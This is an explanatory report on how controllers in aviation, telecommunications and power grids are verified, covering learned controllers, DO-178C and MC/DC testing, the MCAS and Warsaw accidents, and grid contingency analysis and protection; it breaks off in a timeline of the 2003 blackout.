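# Verifying and understanding learned controllers in aviation, telecommunications and power grids

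## What these controllers do and where learned ones are in use

Aircraft, telecommunications networks and power grids rely on controllers, which are programs that read the state of a system and choose the next action for a piece of equipment, such as a rudder, a radio transmitter or a circuit breaker. Engineers have long written controllers as explicit rules, which other engineers can read, test and in part prove correct. Over the past decade, researchers and, more slowly, operators have begun to replace some of those rules with models fitted to data. This change matters for safety because most of the methods these industries use to check software rely on someone having written down what it should do and how.

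### The control loop and its layers

A household thermostat has all the parts of a controller. It measures the room temperature, compares it with a set point and switches the boiler on or off. With a set point of 20 °C, it typically turns the boiler on below 19.5 °C and off above 20.5 °C. Between those temperatures it leaves the boiler as it was, to avoid switching it every few seconds. As the room warms, the thermostat takes a new reading and repeats the cycle.

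Control differs from most other computing because each action changes the measurement on which the next decision depends, so small errors can cancel out or build up. A program that sorts photographs, by contrast, can misclassify one without affecting the next. Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025), in *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, name this feedback as a main obstacle to checking learned control of mobile networks, because the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of time steps.

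Infrastructure contains many such loops, one inside another, and speed is the usual way to tell them apart.

| Layer | Time to act | Aircraft | Telecommunications | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | Flight control software that keeps the aircraft within its limits | Switch to a spare path after a fibre break | Protective relay |
| Regulation | Seconds | Collision avoidance | Division of radio capacity among groups of users | Automatic generation control |
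| Supervision | Minutes | Flight management along the route | Rerouting around congestion | Contingency analysis and redispatch of generators |
| Planning | Hours or days | Departure slots for a crowded airport | Capacity and maintenance planning | Outage scheduling and the day-ahead market |

A protective relay watches the current on a line and opens a breaker when it detects a fault, often within a few cycles of the alternating current (one cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds at 60 hertz). *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a survey of control rooms, covers the slower grid tools. Automatic generation control adjusts power plants to hold the system's frequency and its scheduled exchanges with neighbouring grids. A state estimator works out load and generation at every location, including those where a meter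 has failed. Contingency analysis uses that estimate to compute what would happen if a given line or generator went out of service.

The same layer of control can run at different speeds in different sectors. A base station's scheduler does routine regulation, sharing out radio capacity every millisecond or so, but in the grid only emergency controls act that fast. Open RAN is a set of specifications that lets operators combine radio equipment and control software from different vendors. Soundrarajan and colleagues describe its three tiers of programs: those that act in under 10 milliseconds, those that act in 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and those that take longer than a second. Collision avoidance in an airliner is slower, tracking nearby aircraft about once a second and telling the pilots to climb or descend some 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.

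How much a person can be involved also depends on how quickly the controller must act. Nobody can approve a relay's decision in 50 milliseconds, but a dispatcher with ten minutes to relieve an overloaded line has time to read a recommendation, question it and call a colleague.

### Rule-based and learned controllers

A rule-based controller decides by logic, tables or equations that engineers set down. The rules can be long, and a program can compute some of the numbers in them. ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses a large table of scores for combinations of position and speed. An optimisation program computes the scores from a model of how aircraft meet. ACAS X is still rule-based because engineers wrote the model and the penalties used in the optimisation, and anyone who has the table can look up the entry for a given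 encounter.

A learned controller decides by parameters that a training program fits to data or finds by trial and error in simulation. There are two main ways to train one, and ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that manages about 90 per cent of the electric load in Texas, defines both. In supervised learning the program receives inputs together with the correct outputs, such as past weather and the demand that followed, and learns the mapping from one to the other. In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, tries actions in an environment, receives rewards or penalties and adjusts its choices to raise the total. Put formally, it searches for a policy (a mapping from states to actions) that maximises the expected value of

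r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Soundrarajan and colleagues study a controller of this second kind. Every 250 milliseconds it divides a base station's radio capacity among three slices, which are virtual networks for broadband, connected machines and traffic that needs low delay. It also picks one of three scheduling methods for each slice. Its inputs are the bit rate, the number of packets sent and the amount of data waiting in the buffer. One version is rewarded for a high bit rate and another for a short buffer, which is used as a proxy for low delay. The reward thus reduces the engineers' written instructions to a single number to maximise, and any gap between buffer length and the delay that users notice affects the controller's behaviour.

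Many learned controllers store their policy in a neural network, a chain of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total z through a fixed function. One such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, written ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For example, if the weights are 3 and −2 and the constant is −1, inputs of 2 and 1 give z = 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, so the unit outputs 3. Inputs of 0 and 1 give z = 0 − 2 − 1 = −3, so it outputs 0.

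A single unit is easy to understand, but many units together are hard to analyze. Each unit is either on, passing its value along, or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to a linear formula. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, so a network of 300 units, which is small by present standards, can have up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns.

### Legibility, explanation, verification and validation

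People often confuse four things when they ask whether they can trust such a system. Legibility is how well a competent engineer or operator can tell, from the controller and its records, what it will do and why. An explanation is an account of a particular decision or pattern of decisions, often produced afterwards by a second program. Verification shows that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation shows that those requirements are the right ones for the use.

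A system can have any one of these without the others. An engineer can read the thermostat's rule and quickly verify that the boiler comes on below 19.5 °C. But if the installer has hung the thermostat above a radiator, the house will still be cold even though the software meets its requirement, because the requirement concerns the wrong spot in the room. Conversely, a mathematical proof may establish that a neural network never advises a turn towards another aircraft within some range of positions, even though a reader can learn nothing from the network's weights.

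Readable rules can also perform badly. ERCOT has used a rule-based model to find errors in the data behind its real-time electricity prices. In its own review, ERCOT described the process as slow and error-prone, and said some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months.

Explaining a controller's decisions does not guarantee how it will behave, though the two are easily confused. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, gives each input a share of the credit for a model's output. Soundrarajan and colleagues note that SHAP can take several hours to explain a model as a whole, while the network makes decisions within milliseconds or seconds. A more serious limitation is that even an accurate list of which inputs mattered does not show whether the controller will keep delay below the limit the operator has promised its customers, so they treat verification as a separate task.

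### Why operators want learned controllers

Learned controllers are attractive first because they are fast. Training takes a long time, but a trained network produces a result in a fraction of a second. Grid operators use an optimisation called security-constrained optimal power flow to look for a low-cost dispatch of generators that would still work after the loss of a line or a plant. ERCOT finds this so computationally demanding that it has to limit the range of studies it runs in real time, and it lists a learned model as a possible way to run more of them.

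Some problems also have too many cases for engineers to work through by hand, although they can write sensible rules of thumb. There are 1,326 ways to divide all 50 blocks of a radio carrier's capacity among three slices. With a choice of three scheduling methods for each slice, there are 35,802 configurations, and the best one changes as users move and traffic shifts.

The third reason, compression, comes from aviation. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, needs a table of about two gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified avionics. Researchers trained neural networks to approximate the table's scores in a few megabytes. This saves memory but does not improve on the table's decisions, and it raises the question of where the approximation is wrong.

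### Where learned controllers are in service

The learned systems in routine use on the power grid mostly forecast and rank. A person or a rule-based program uses their output to make a decision, so few of them are controllers in the strict sense. ERCOT uses one learned tool to forecast the charge held in the grid's batteries and another to forecast the demand of large flexible loads. Every hour, both tools forecast the next two hours, the next day and the next week. Each forecast averages the results of several models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast in some extreme weather. In August 2025, ERCOT was still developing a learned replacement for its price-checking rules, and had only listed the use of learned models to speed up power-flow studies as an idea. It attributes the slow pace of adoption partly to the difficulty of interpreting such models.

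Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. New York regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in the growing use of AI to manage utilities, according to Walton (2026) in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

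Learned controllers that choose actions for the grid are much rarer. Voltage control has attracted the most ambitious work, but *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes real-world use of reinforcement learning there as underexplored. The team behind that paper includes staff of the New England grid operator. One known exception is in China, where developers installed a prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu's provincial power company. It exchanges data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes. The published evidence for it consists largely of numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid, rather than a record of unsupervised operation.

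Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are also being tried in the control room. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid, has worked with the software vendor OATI on agents, which are language models that can search records and call other programs to carry out a task. These agents help staff review requests to take lines and power plants out of service for maintenance. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO officials Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe a prototype that flags anomalies in new requests and recommends next steps, while operators make the final decision. CAISO's chief executive still called it a pilot at the end of 2025 in Mainzer (2025), *ISO 2025 Year in Review*.

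By mid-2026 the vendor was claiming more. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, says that the agents are live in production and analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, while a day's outages take some 40 hours of analysts' time. Khuhro is an OATI executive summarising a panel that OATI convened, although a CAISO adviser presented the results. The article does not say how many faulty requests the agents miss. Asked about missed events, the panel recommended comparing results with classical methods and using a human reviewer as a second line of defence. The task is also more modest than the word "agent" suggests. In Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, a member of the project says that the system finds the few documents and paragraphs that matter for each outage and does not really make predictions.

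Other grid agents are still in research. Argonne National Laboratory has built GridMind, a conversational assistant that runs established analysis tools for operators. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing Amazon Web Services tools in its own operations centre and warns that language models produce false answers. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools to speed up the studies that precede a new grid connection and to support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). The industry has not yet agreed on a test of when such tools are ready. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has brought together more than 25 organisations to write one, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in electricity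 supply.

Telecommunications leaves less room for controllers that only advise, because a person cannot review a decision that recurs every 250 milliseconds. The slicing agent that Soundrarajan and colleagues examined acts on its own, but it ran on an emulated city network, so their results don't show how it would perform with paying customers. In commercial networks, equipment makers sell learned functions that save energy by putting idle radio equipment to sleep, though they mostly measured the advertised savings themselves. In 2025 Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud also announced a language-model agent for the radio network. The companies say it detects faults and carries out corrective actions. If so, it has more authority than CAISO's agent.

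Civil aviation is the most cautious of the three, and its certification rules require more evidence when a failure would have worse consequences. The compressed ACAS Xu networks are the field's standard research example, but airliners do not carry them. Military test flying has gone further. In 2023, the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA let learned controllers fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock combat against a piloted F-16, with safety pilots on board who could take over.

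Operators also have to decide whether a controller keeps learning once it is in use. The panel that Khuhro describes advised against continuously retraining a model on the live state of the grid, because control room staff have to be able to reproduce and validate what their software does. The Jiangsu prototype instead combined offline training with periodic online updates. ERCOT observes that the grid is changing, at times very fast, and that its models need continual tuning to keep up. A controller that stops learning therefore gradually goes out of date, and each new version has to be checked again.

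## How rule-based flight software is verified

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show a regulator that the aircraft's systems, including their software, are safe. The safety argument starts with the harm a failure could do and continues down to individual lines of code. One example of such a system is the ground spoilers, panels that rise from the top of the wing after touchdown and destroy its lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels and the brakes can grip.

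On early Airbus A320s, a computer raised the spoilers if the left main landing gear carried weight (A) and the right one did too (B), or if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots (C). Slightly simplified, the rule was "(A and B) or C".

### From hazard to probability target

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways each function can fail and what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. For example, spoilers that stay down after landing lengthen the stopping distance, and spoilers that rise just before landing can drop the aircraft onto the ground.

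The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines five severity classes. The table lists the probability limits from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) and the matching software levels in DO-178C, the standard that developers of airborne software follow.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
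|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or extra workload | About 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
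| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

The same program can fall into different classes depending on its use. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) assesses an experimental program that identifies which lamps are connected to an aircraft's computers. If the program detects nothing, the failure has no safety effect in cabin lighting but is hazardous in emergency lighting. If it mistakes another device for a lamp and sends it power, the failure is catastrophic because it could start a fire.

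The figure of one in a billion comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That allowed a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such faults together. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed to it have proved acceptably safe in service, but warns against treating it as a target for the accident rate.

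The limit means that the failure should not happen in the lifetime of a whole fleet. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, they accumulate 300 million hours, and a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour would occur 0.3 times on average.

Designers must show that a catastrophic failure has a low probability. They must also assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft would survive. Even the one-line spoiler rule has to meet this requirement. If C came from one wheel-speed sensor, a fault in that sensor could raise the spoilers in the air, so the designers need several independent readings or a further condition that blocks the command.

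### Why software has no failure rate

Valves and circuit boards wear out, and engineers can estimate how often from the records of thousands like them, then combine the estimates. Suppose the spoilers rise in flight only if two independent computers both give a false command, and each does so about once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both do so during the same one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit.

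Multiplying the two computers' failure probabilities is wrong if both run the same faulty program. Given the same inputs, they make the same mistake at the same moment, so the second computer adds no protection against it. Software also doesn't wear out. An error is present from the first day but has no effect until certain inputs trigger it.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), an earlier edition of the guidance, left software out of the probability calculation because it is not feasible to determine the number and kind of errors that remain after design and testing. Flight testing cannot establish the failure rate either, because a billion hours of flight would take one aircraft more than 100,000 years.

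The industry therefore controls how developers write and check the software, which is called development assurance. The hazard class determines the software level, which determines how much checking the developers must do. DO-178C sets out that work as objectives, such as showing that the software's requirements agree with those of the system around it. Developers generally propose how to meet the objectives, though for some objectives at the higher levels, someone other than the author must do the checking. A Level A certificate records the work done on a program, and safety engineers are not allowed to use it in their calculations as a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

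*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces the DO-178 standard back to 1982. A complete rewrite in 1992 introduced the current five levels. The current version, which a joint US and European committee finished in 2011, mostly corrects and clarifies the 1992 text, and it still discusses statistical approaches. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists software reliability models and service history in its section on alternative methods.

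Rushby (2015) says in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that his view of probabilistic methods is more optimistic than the view in the NASA report from which his own report grew. One idea is to treat all the checking as evidence for the probability that a program contains no errors, and so will never fail however long it flies. It is difficult to justify a number for that probability.

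### Tracing requirements to code and back

DO-178C organizes development into layers, from the system requirements down to the code, and each layer has to agree with the one above it. For the spoilers, the layers might look like this.

| Layer | Simplified example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The spoilers extend promptly after touchdown and never in flight |
| High-level software requirement | The software commands extension when both main gear legs carry weight or the wheels turn faster than 72 knots |
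| Low-level software requirement | Set A to true when the left leg's load exceeds its threshold; set B and C likewise; command extension if (A and B) or C |
| Source code | `extend := (A and B) or C;` |
| Test | With weight on the right leg only and the wheels stopped, the software gives no command |

Developers keep records that link requirements, code and tests in both directions. They can trace a requirement down to see whether any code implements it and any test checks it, or trace a piece of code up to the requirement that justifies its presence. Rushby reads the standard's reviews of high-level requirements in the same way. In his reading, two of the objectives establish that the software requirements include everything in the system requirements and add nothing to them. He interprets some of the other five, such as the objective that the requirements be verifiable, as ways to raise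 confidence in the result.

Software sometimes needs behavior that the system requirement does not mention. For example, it may need to ignore a wheel-speed reading that lasts only a few milliseconds, because electrical noise can cause one. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement. The developer has to write it down and pass it to the safety engineers, who check whether it creates a new hazard, such as a delay in deploying the spoilers if the filter waits too long.

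Testers use the requirements to write tests for both normal inputs and abnormal ones, such as a sensor value out of range. These tests show that the software does what it should. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that they cannot by themselves show that it does nothing else, because code without a requirement has no test. For example, if a developer leaves in a routine that raises the spoilers for inspection on the ground, and no requirement mentions it, every test can pass while the routine remains in the aircraft's software.

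In structural coverage analysis, a tool records which parts of the program ran during the requirements-based tests, and the developers must account for whatever did not run. If they forgot a test or failed to write down a requirement, they add it. If the code has no purpose, they remove it. If it is there for another version of the aircraft, they have to show that it cannot run on this one. An unexplained routine shows up in both coverage analysis and tracing, because no test has reached it and it has no link to a requirement above it.

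### Modified condition/decision coverage

The software level determines how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Level C requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Level B also requires every decision (a whole logical expression, such as "(A and B) or C") to come out true at least once and false at least once. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition (A, B and C here) can change the decision's outcome on its own.

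Three conditions give eight combinations of true and false. For the spoiler rule, four are enough.

| Test | A: weight on left leg | B: weight on right leg | C: wheels above 72 knots | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A matters. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. At Level B, tests 1 and 2 would be enough, because the decision is true in one and false in the other. But a program that checked only A would also pass both tests. Test 3 would expose a program that ignored B, and test 4 would expose one that ignored C.

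A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 20 conditions, the minimum is 21 tests instead of 1,048,576. This reduction makes MC/DC practical, but it can still be expensive. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports a survey in which many aviation developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. NASA's software engineering handbook advises engineers to rewrite a requirement with several conditions as simpler requirements where they can.

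The smaller number of tests can also miss errors. Suppose the programmer types "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one side is true, in place of "or". The faulty rule passes all four tests in the table and satisfies MC/DC. Yet it keeps the spoilers down on an ordinary landing, when both legs carry weight and the wheels are turning fast. Any tester working from the requirements would try that case and find the mistake. For this reason Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage "is a measure, not a method or a test". It measures how far a set of tests has exercised the code, but the tests themselves must still come from the requirements.

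### Generated code, static analysis and proof

Engineers write much flight control software as diagrams of connected blocks for filters, limits and logical operations, and a code generator turns the diagrams into source code. DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, covers this method. The diagram serves as a requirement, so reviewers have to check it against the layer of requirements above it. If the developers want to skip checking the generated code, they must first qualify the generator under a companion document, DO-330, by producing evidence that it is reliable enough for that use. Generating the code removes typing errors such as the "exclusive or", but it also reproduces any mistake in the diagram.

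Static analysis examines code without running it. A tool can, for example, track the range of values each variable can take. If a speed lies between 0 and 400 and the program divides by the speed minus 500, the divisor lies between −500 and −100, so division by zero is impossible. If the speed could reach 600, the divisor's range would include zero and the tool would raise an alarm. The alarm would be false if another part of the program ruled out a speed of exactly 500. A sound tool computes ranges that may be too wide but never omit a possible value, so it never misses a real error of the kind it checks for.

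Airbus has used this method on full-size programs. In November 2003, Astrée, an analyser that Patrick Cousot and colleagues developed in Paris, proved that the A340's primary flight control software had no run-time errors such as division by zero or arithmetic overflow. The program had about 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 80 minutes on a desktop computer. For the A380, Airbus engineers also replaced some tests of individual routines with mathematical proofs. They specified what must be true of each routine's outputs for permitted inputs, and a proof tool checked that the code always met the specification.

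DO-333, the 2011 supplement on formal methods, sets out when developers can claim certification credit for proofs. The method must be sound, and developers must justify every assumption. If proofs replace tests, developers must also show that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing extra, because they can no longer rely on structural coverage to reveal these problems. They must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about source code doesn't cover the compiler or the hardware.

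A proof covers all inputs, while even the best tests cover only a sample. A proof about the spoilers could establish that the software never commands extension while both legs are unloaded and the wheels are still. It could not establish that an aircraft on the runway always has weight on both legs or fast-turning wheels, because that is a claim about landings, not the code.

### Correct code and wrong requirements

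That claim proved false at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. A Lufthansa A320 landed in heavy rain while banked to the right, so its right main gear touched the runway first. The wheels on that gear slid on the water without spinning up to speed. A was therefore false, B true and C false, as in test 2 in the table, so the software correctly kept the spoilers down. They rose only when the left gear settled about nine seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

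Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, involved the same kind of error and killed 346 people in all. In both, a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading.

Boeing had added MCAS because of the MAX's larger engines, which sit further forward and higher than those of earlier 737s. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is high, the engine housings add lift, so the pilot needs less force on the control column than certification rules require. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the first design, it worked only at high speed, needed a second signal from an accelerometer and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low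 speeds, dropped the accelerometer requirement and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. MCAS read only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. It could also act again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming against it.

Boeing's safety assessment classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise and promptly correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating the sensor fault that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude alerts that the fault would also trigger. On the Lion Air flight, the faulty sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control.

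The MCAS code could have passed every verification method in this section. It was required, in essence, to push the nose down when the measured angle was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. Developers can trace that rule to its code, test it to MC/DC and prove that the code follows it, but none of this would show that the measured angle may be wrong. The decisive error came earlier, when Boeing classed the failure as major. A major failure is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 hours, and the ban on single points of failure does not apply to it. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, a design that relied on one sensor would have broken the rules before coding began.

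The 737 MAX also had an ordinary software fault, in which the code did not meet its requirements. Boeing required an alert on every aircraft when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the display software enabled it only for airlines that had bought an optional indicator. Boeing discovered the fault in 2017 and decided that the fix could wait for a later update. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. Verification should have caught the fault, though the alert would only have informed the crew, not stopped MCAS.

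The boundary between software and system is deliberate. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and concluded that it relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the system requirements given to the software developers. Three years before the Lion Air crash, Rushby wrote that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, though some had come from faulty requirements, which fall outside the standard. That record is good evidence that the process produces code that meets its requirements, but weaker evidence about which of the 71 objectives are responsible, since the standard gives no explicit rationale for them. Rushby adds that the record becomes a less certain guide as new kinds of system differ from the earlier ones on which it is based.

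The changes after the crashes therefore focused on requirements and assumptions. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and cannot move the tail further than a pilot can counter with the control column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to return to service in November 2020. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA follows an instruction from Congress by telling manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly. It also tells them to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. The FAA still considers the probability of crew error impossible to calculate, and it lets engineers assume that pilots will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable.

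## How rule-based grid control and protection are verified

Grid engineers check equipment and settings in advance, as aviation engineers do. Aviation engineers can verify each version of an airliner's software once because the wiring stays the same from one flight to the next. A power grid changes all day as demand rises and falls, generators start and stop, and crews take lines out for repair, so grid engineers also recompute every few minutes whether the grid in its present condition could withstand a failure.

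### State estimation

That computation needs an accurate picture of the grid. Instruments in substations and power plants report breaker positions, voltages and power flows every few seconds, but they do not cover every line and some readings are wrong. A state estimator combines the readings with a mathematical model of the network and finds the voltages that fit them best. In the usual method it minimises

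Σ ((zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)²

where x is the set of voltages at all the substations, zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what that reading would be if x were true, and σᵢ is the instrument's typical error. Accurate instruments therefore count for more.

Suppose meters show 100 megawatts (MW) entering a substation, and 61 and 42 MW leaving it on two lines. The readings cannot all be right, because they show 103 MW leaving and only 100 MW entering. If the meters are equally accurate, the best fit moves each reading by 1 MW, to 101 MW in and 60 and 41 MW out. A mismatch of 60 MW would suggest a broken meter or an error in the model. For example, if the model still includes a line that has tripped, the estimator may find no set of voltages that fits the readings, and so give no usable answer.

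### The N-1 rule

Operators use contingency analysis to check whether the grid's estimated state meets the N-1 rule. A grid with N lines, transformers and generators in service meets this rule if the loss of any one of them would leave all the others within their limits.

For example, a power plant supplies a city over three parallel lines. Lines A and B are identical. Line C has twice their impedance (opposition to the flow of current), so it carries half as much power as each of them. The table shows the flows in MW at two levels of output.

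| Line | Rating | Plant sends 1,000 | Same, after A trips | Plant sends 900 | Same, after A trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 400 | 0 | 360 | 0 |
| B | 600 | 400 | 667 | 360 | 600 |
| C | 350 | 200 | 333 | 180 | 300 |

When the plant sends 1,000 MW, every line has spare capacity, but losing line A would overload line B. This violates the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component, so the plant can safely send only 900 MW.

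If A trips at 900 MW, B and C stay within their ratings, but the grid is no longer secure because losing B would then put all 900 MW on C. The operator has to cut the flow to 350 MW before anything else fails, by starting generators near the city or, if there are none, by disconnecting customers.

The rule covers single failures because there are too many combinations to check. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes a model of the eastern North American grid with about 55,000 lines and transformers and more than 6,000 generators. This model has about 61,000 possible single failures and about 1.9 billion possible pairs. Planners study selected pairs, and the computing time required is one reason for the interest in learned power-flow models.

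### Protective relays

Contingency analysis assumes that a faulty line disconnects quickly and that healthy lines stay connected, which is the job of protective relays. A simple overcurrent relay has two main settings: a pickup current, above which it starts timing, and a time multiplier T. One widely used international standard gives the delay in seconds as

t = T × 0.14 / (M^0.02 − 1)

where M is the measured current divided by the pickup current. With T = 0.1 and a fault current ten times the pickup, the relay trips after 0.30 seconds. Engineers might set the next relay back towards the power source to T = 0.2, so that it trips after 0.59 seconds with the same current and pickup. The relay nearer the fault then normally clears it before the other one acts. If its breaker jams, the relay further back clears the fault about 0.3 seconds later, though more customers lose power. This arrangement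 is called time grading. The margin has to allow for the time a breaker takes to open and for errors in timing.

Many transmission lines have distance relays, which use the ratio of voltage to current to estimate how far away a fault is. A typical relay trips at once for a fault in the first 80 per cent of its line. It waits about a third of a second for a fault just past the far end, and a second or more for one further away, in a backup region called zone 3.

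Engineers at a neighbouring utility can predict all this from a settings sheet and a published curve, without reading the relay's program. Technicians can also check it directly with an injection test, in which they disconnect the relay from the line's instruments, feed it a known current and time its response. At ten times the pickup current, the first relay in the example should trip after about 0.30 seconds.

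Passing a relay test shows that the relay works, but not that the line will disconnect. Texas RE, which enforces grid reliability standards in Texas, counts the sensing devices, communications, batteries and trip circuits as part of a protection system, along with the relay. A dead battery can keep a breaker closed even when the relay works correctly.

### Remedial action schemes

Relays isolate faulty equipment. A remedial action scheme also changes a healthy part of the grid to protect the rest. In the three-line example, a scheme could cut the plant's output by 100 MW as soon as A trips, which would limit B to 600 MW. With this scheme, the plant could send 1,000 MW in normal conditions without a new line.

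The scheme can fail by doing nothing when A trips, which leaves B overloaded, or by cutting output when A is healthy. Guarding against one failure can make the other more likely. For example, if designers add a second sensor and let either one trigger the scheme, it is less likely to miss a real trip but more likely to act on a false signal. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree guards against a single faulty sensor, whether it misses a trip or sends a false signal.

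The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the continent's main grids. Its standard PRC-012-2, set out in *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), includes two tests for these schemes. If one component malfunctions and sets off the scheme by mistake, the grid must remain stable and within its limits, with no cascade of further outages. If one component fails when the scheme is needed, the grid must still perform as required for the event that called for the scheme. Schemes whose failure could not cause instability or a cascade are exempt from both tests.

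The standard also sets out checks over the life of a scheme.

| When | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before a scheme enters service, changes its function or retires | Owner and reliability coordinator | The owner submits drawings, logic, settings and studies; the coordinator reviews them, normally within four months, and must approve |
| Within 120 days of an operation, or a failure to operate | Owner | Checks whether the right conditions triggered the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it caused another |
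| At least every five years | Planning coordinator | Studies the scheme again on the current grid, including its interactions with other schemes |
| At least every six years, or twelve for exempt schemes | Owner | Tests the scheme with the settings and logic in service |

A reliability coordinator oversees a wide area in real time. NERC assigns it the review because it can see effects on neighbouring areas and is less likely to have a stake in the scheme. If a check finds a deficiency, the scheme's owner has six months to submit a plan to correct it.

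US regulators approved these rules, PRC-012-2, in 2017, and NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* gave the industry three years to prepare. Regulators had ruled earlier versions unenforceable, partly because they were "fill in the blank" standards that left the criteria to regional bodies, according to Henneberg and Erwin in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*.

The checks still leave gaps. Owners may test a scheme in segments if they cannot test it from end to end, and NERC acknowledges that some regions used to test more often. The flow at which a scheme becomes active determines when it can act, but an owner can lower that threshold from 500 to 450 MW without a new outside review because the standard does not treat this as a change of function.

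### The 2003 blackout

Northern Ohio had few automatic safeguards of this kind on 14 August 2003, when a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The blackout began in the territory of FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO). The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the afternoon's events.

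| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops giving usable results |
| 13:31 | A 597 MW generating unit in northern Ohio trips |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's control room receives its last valid alarm |
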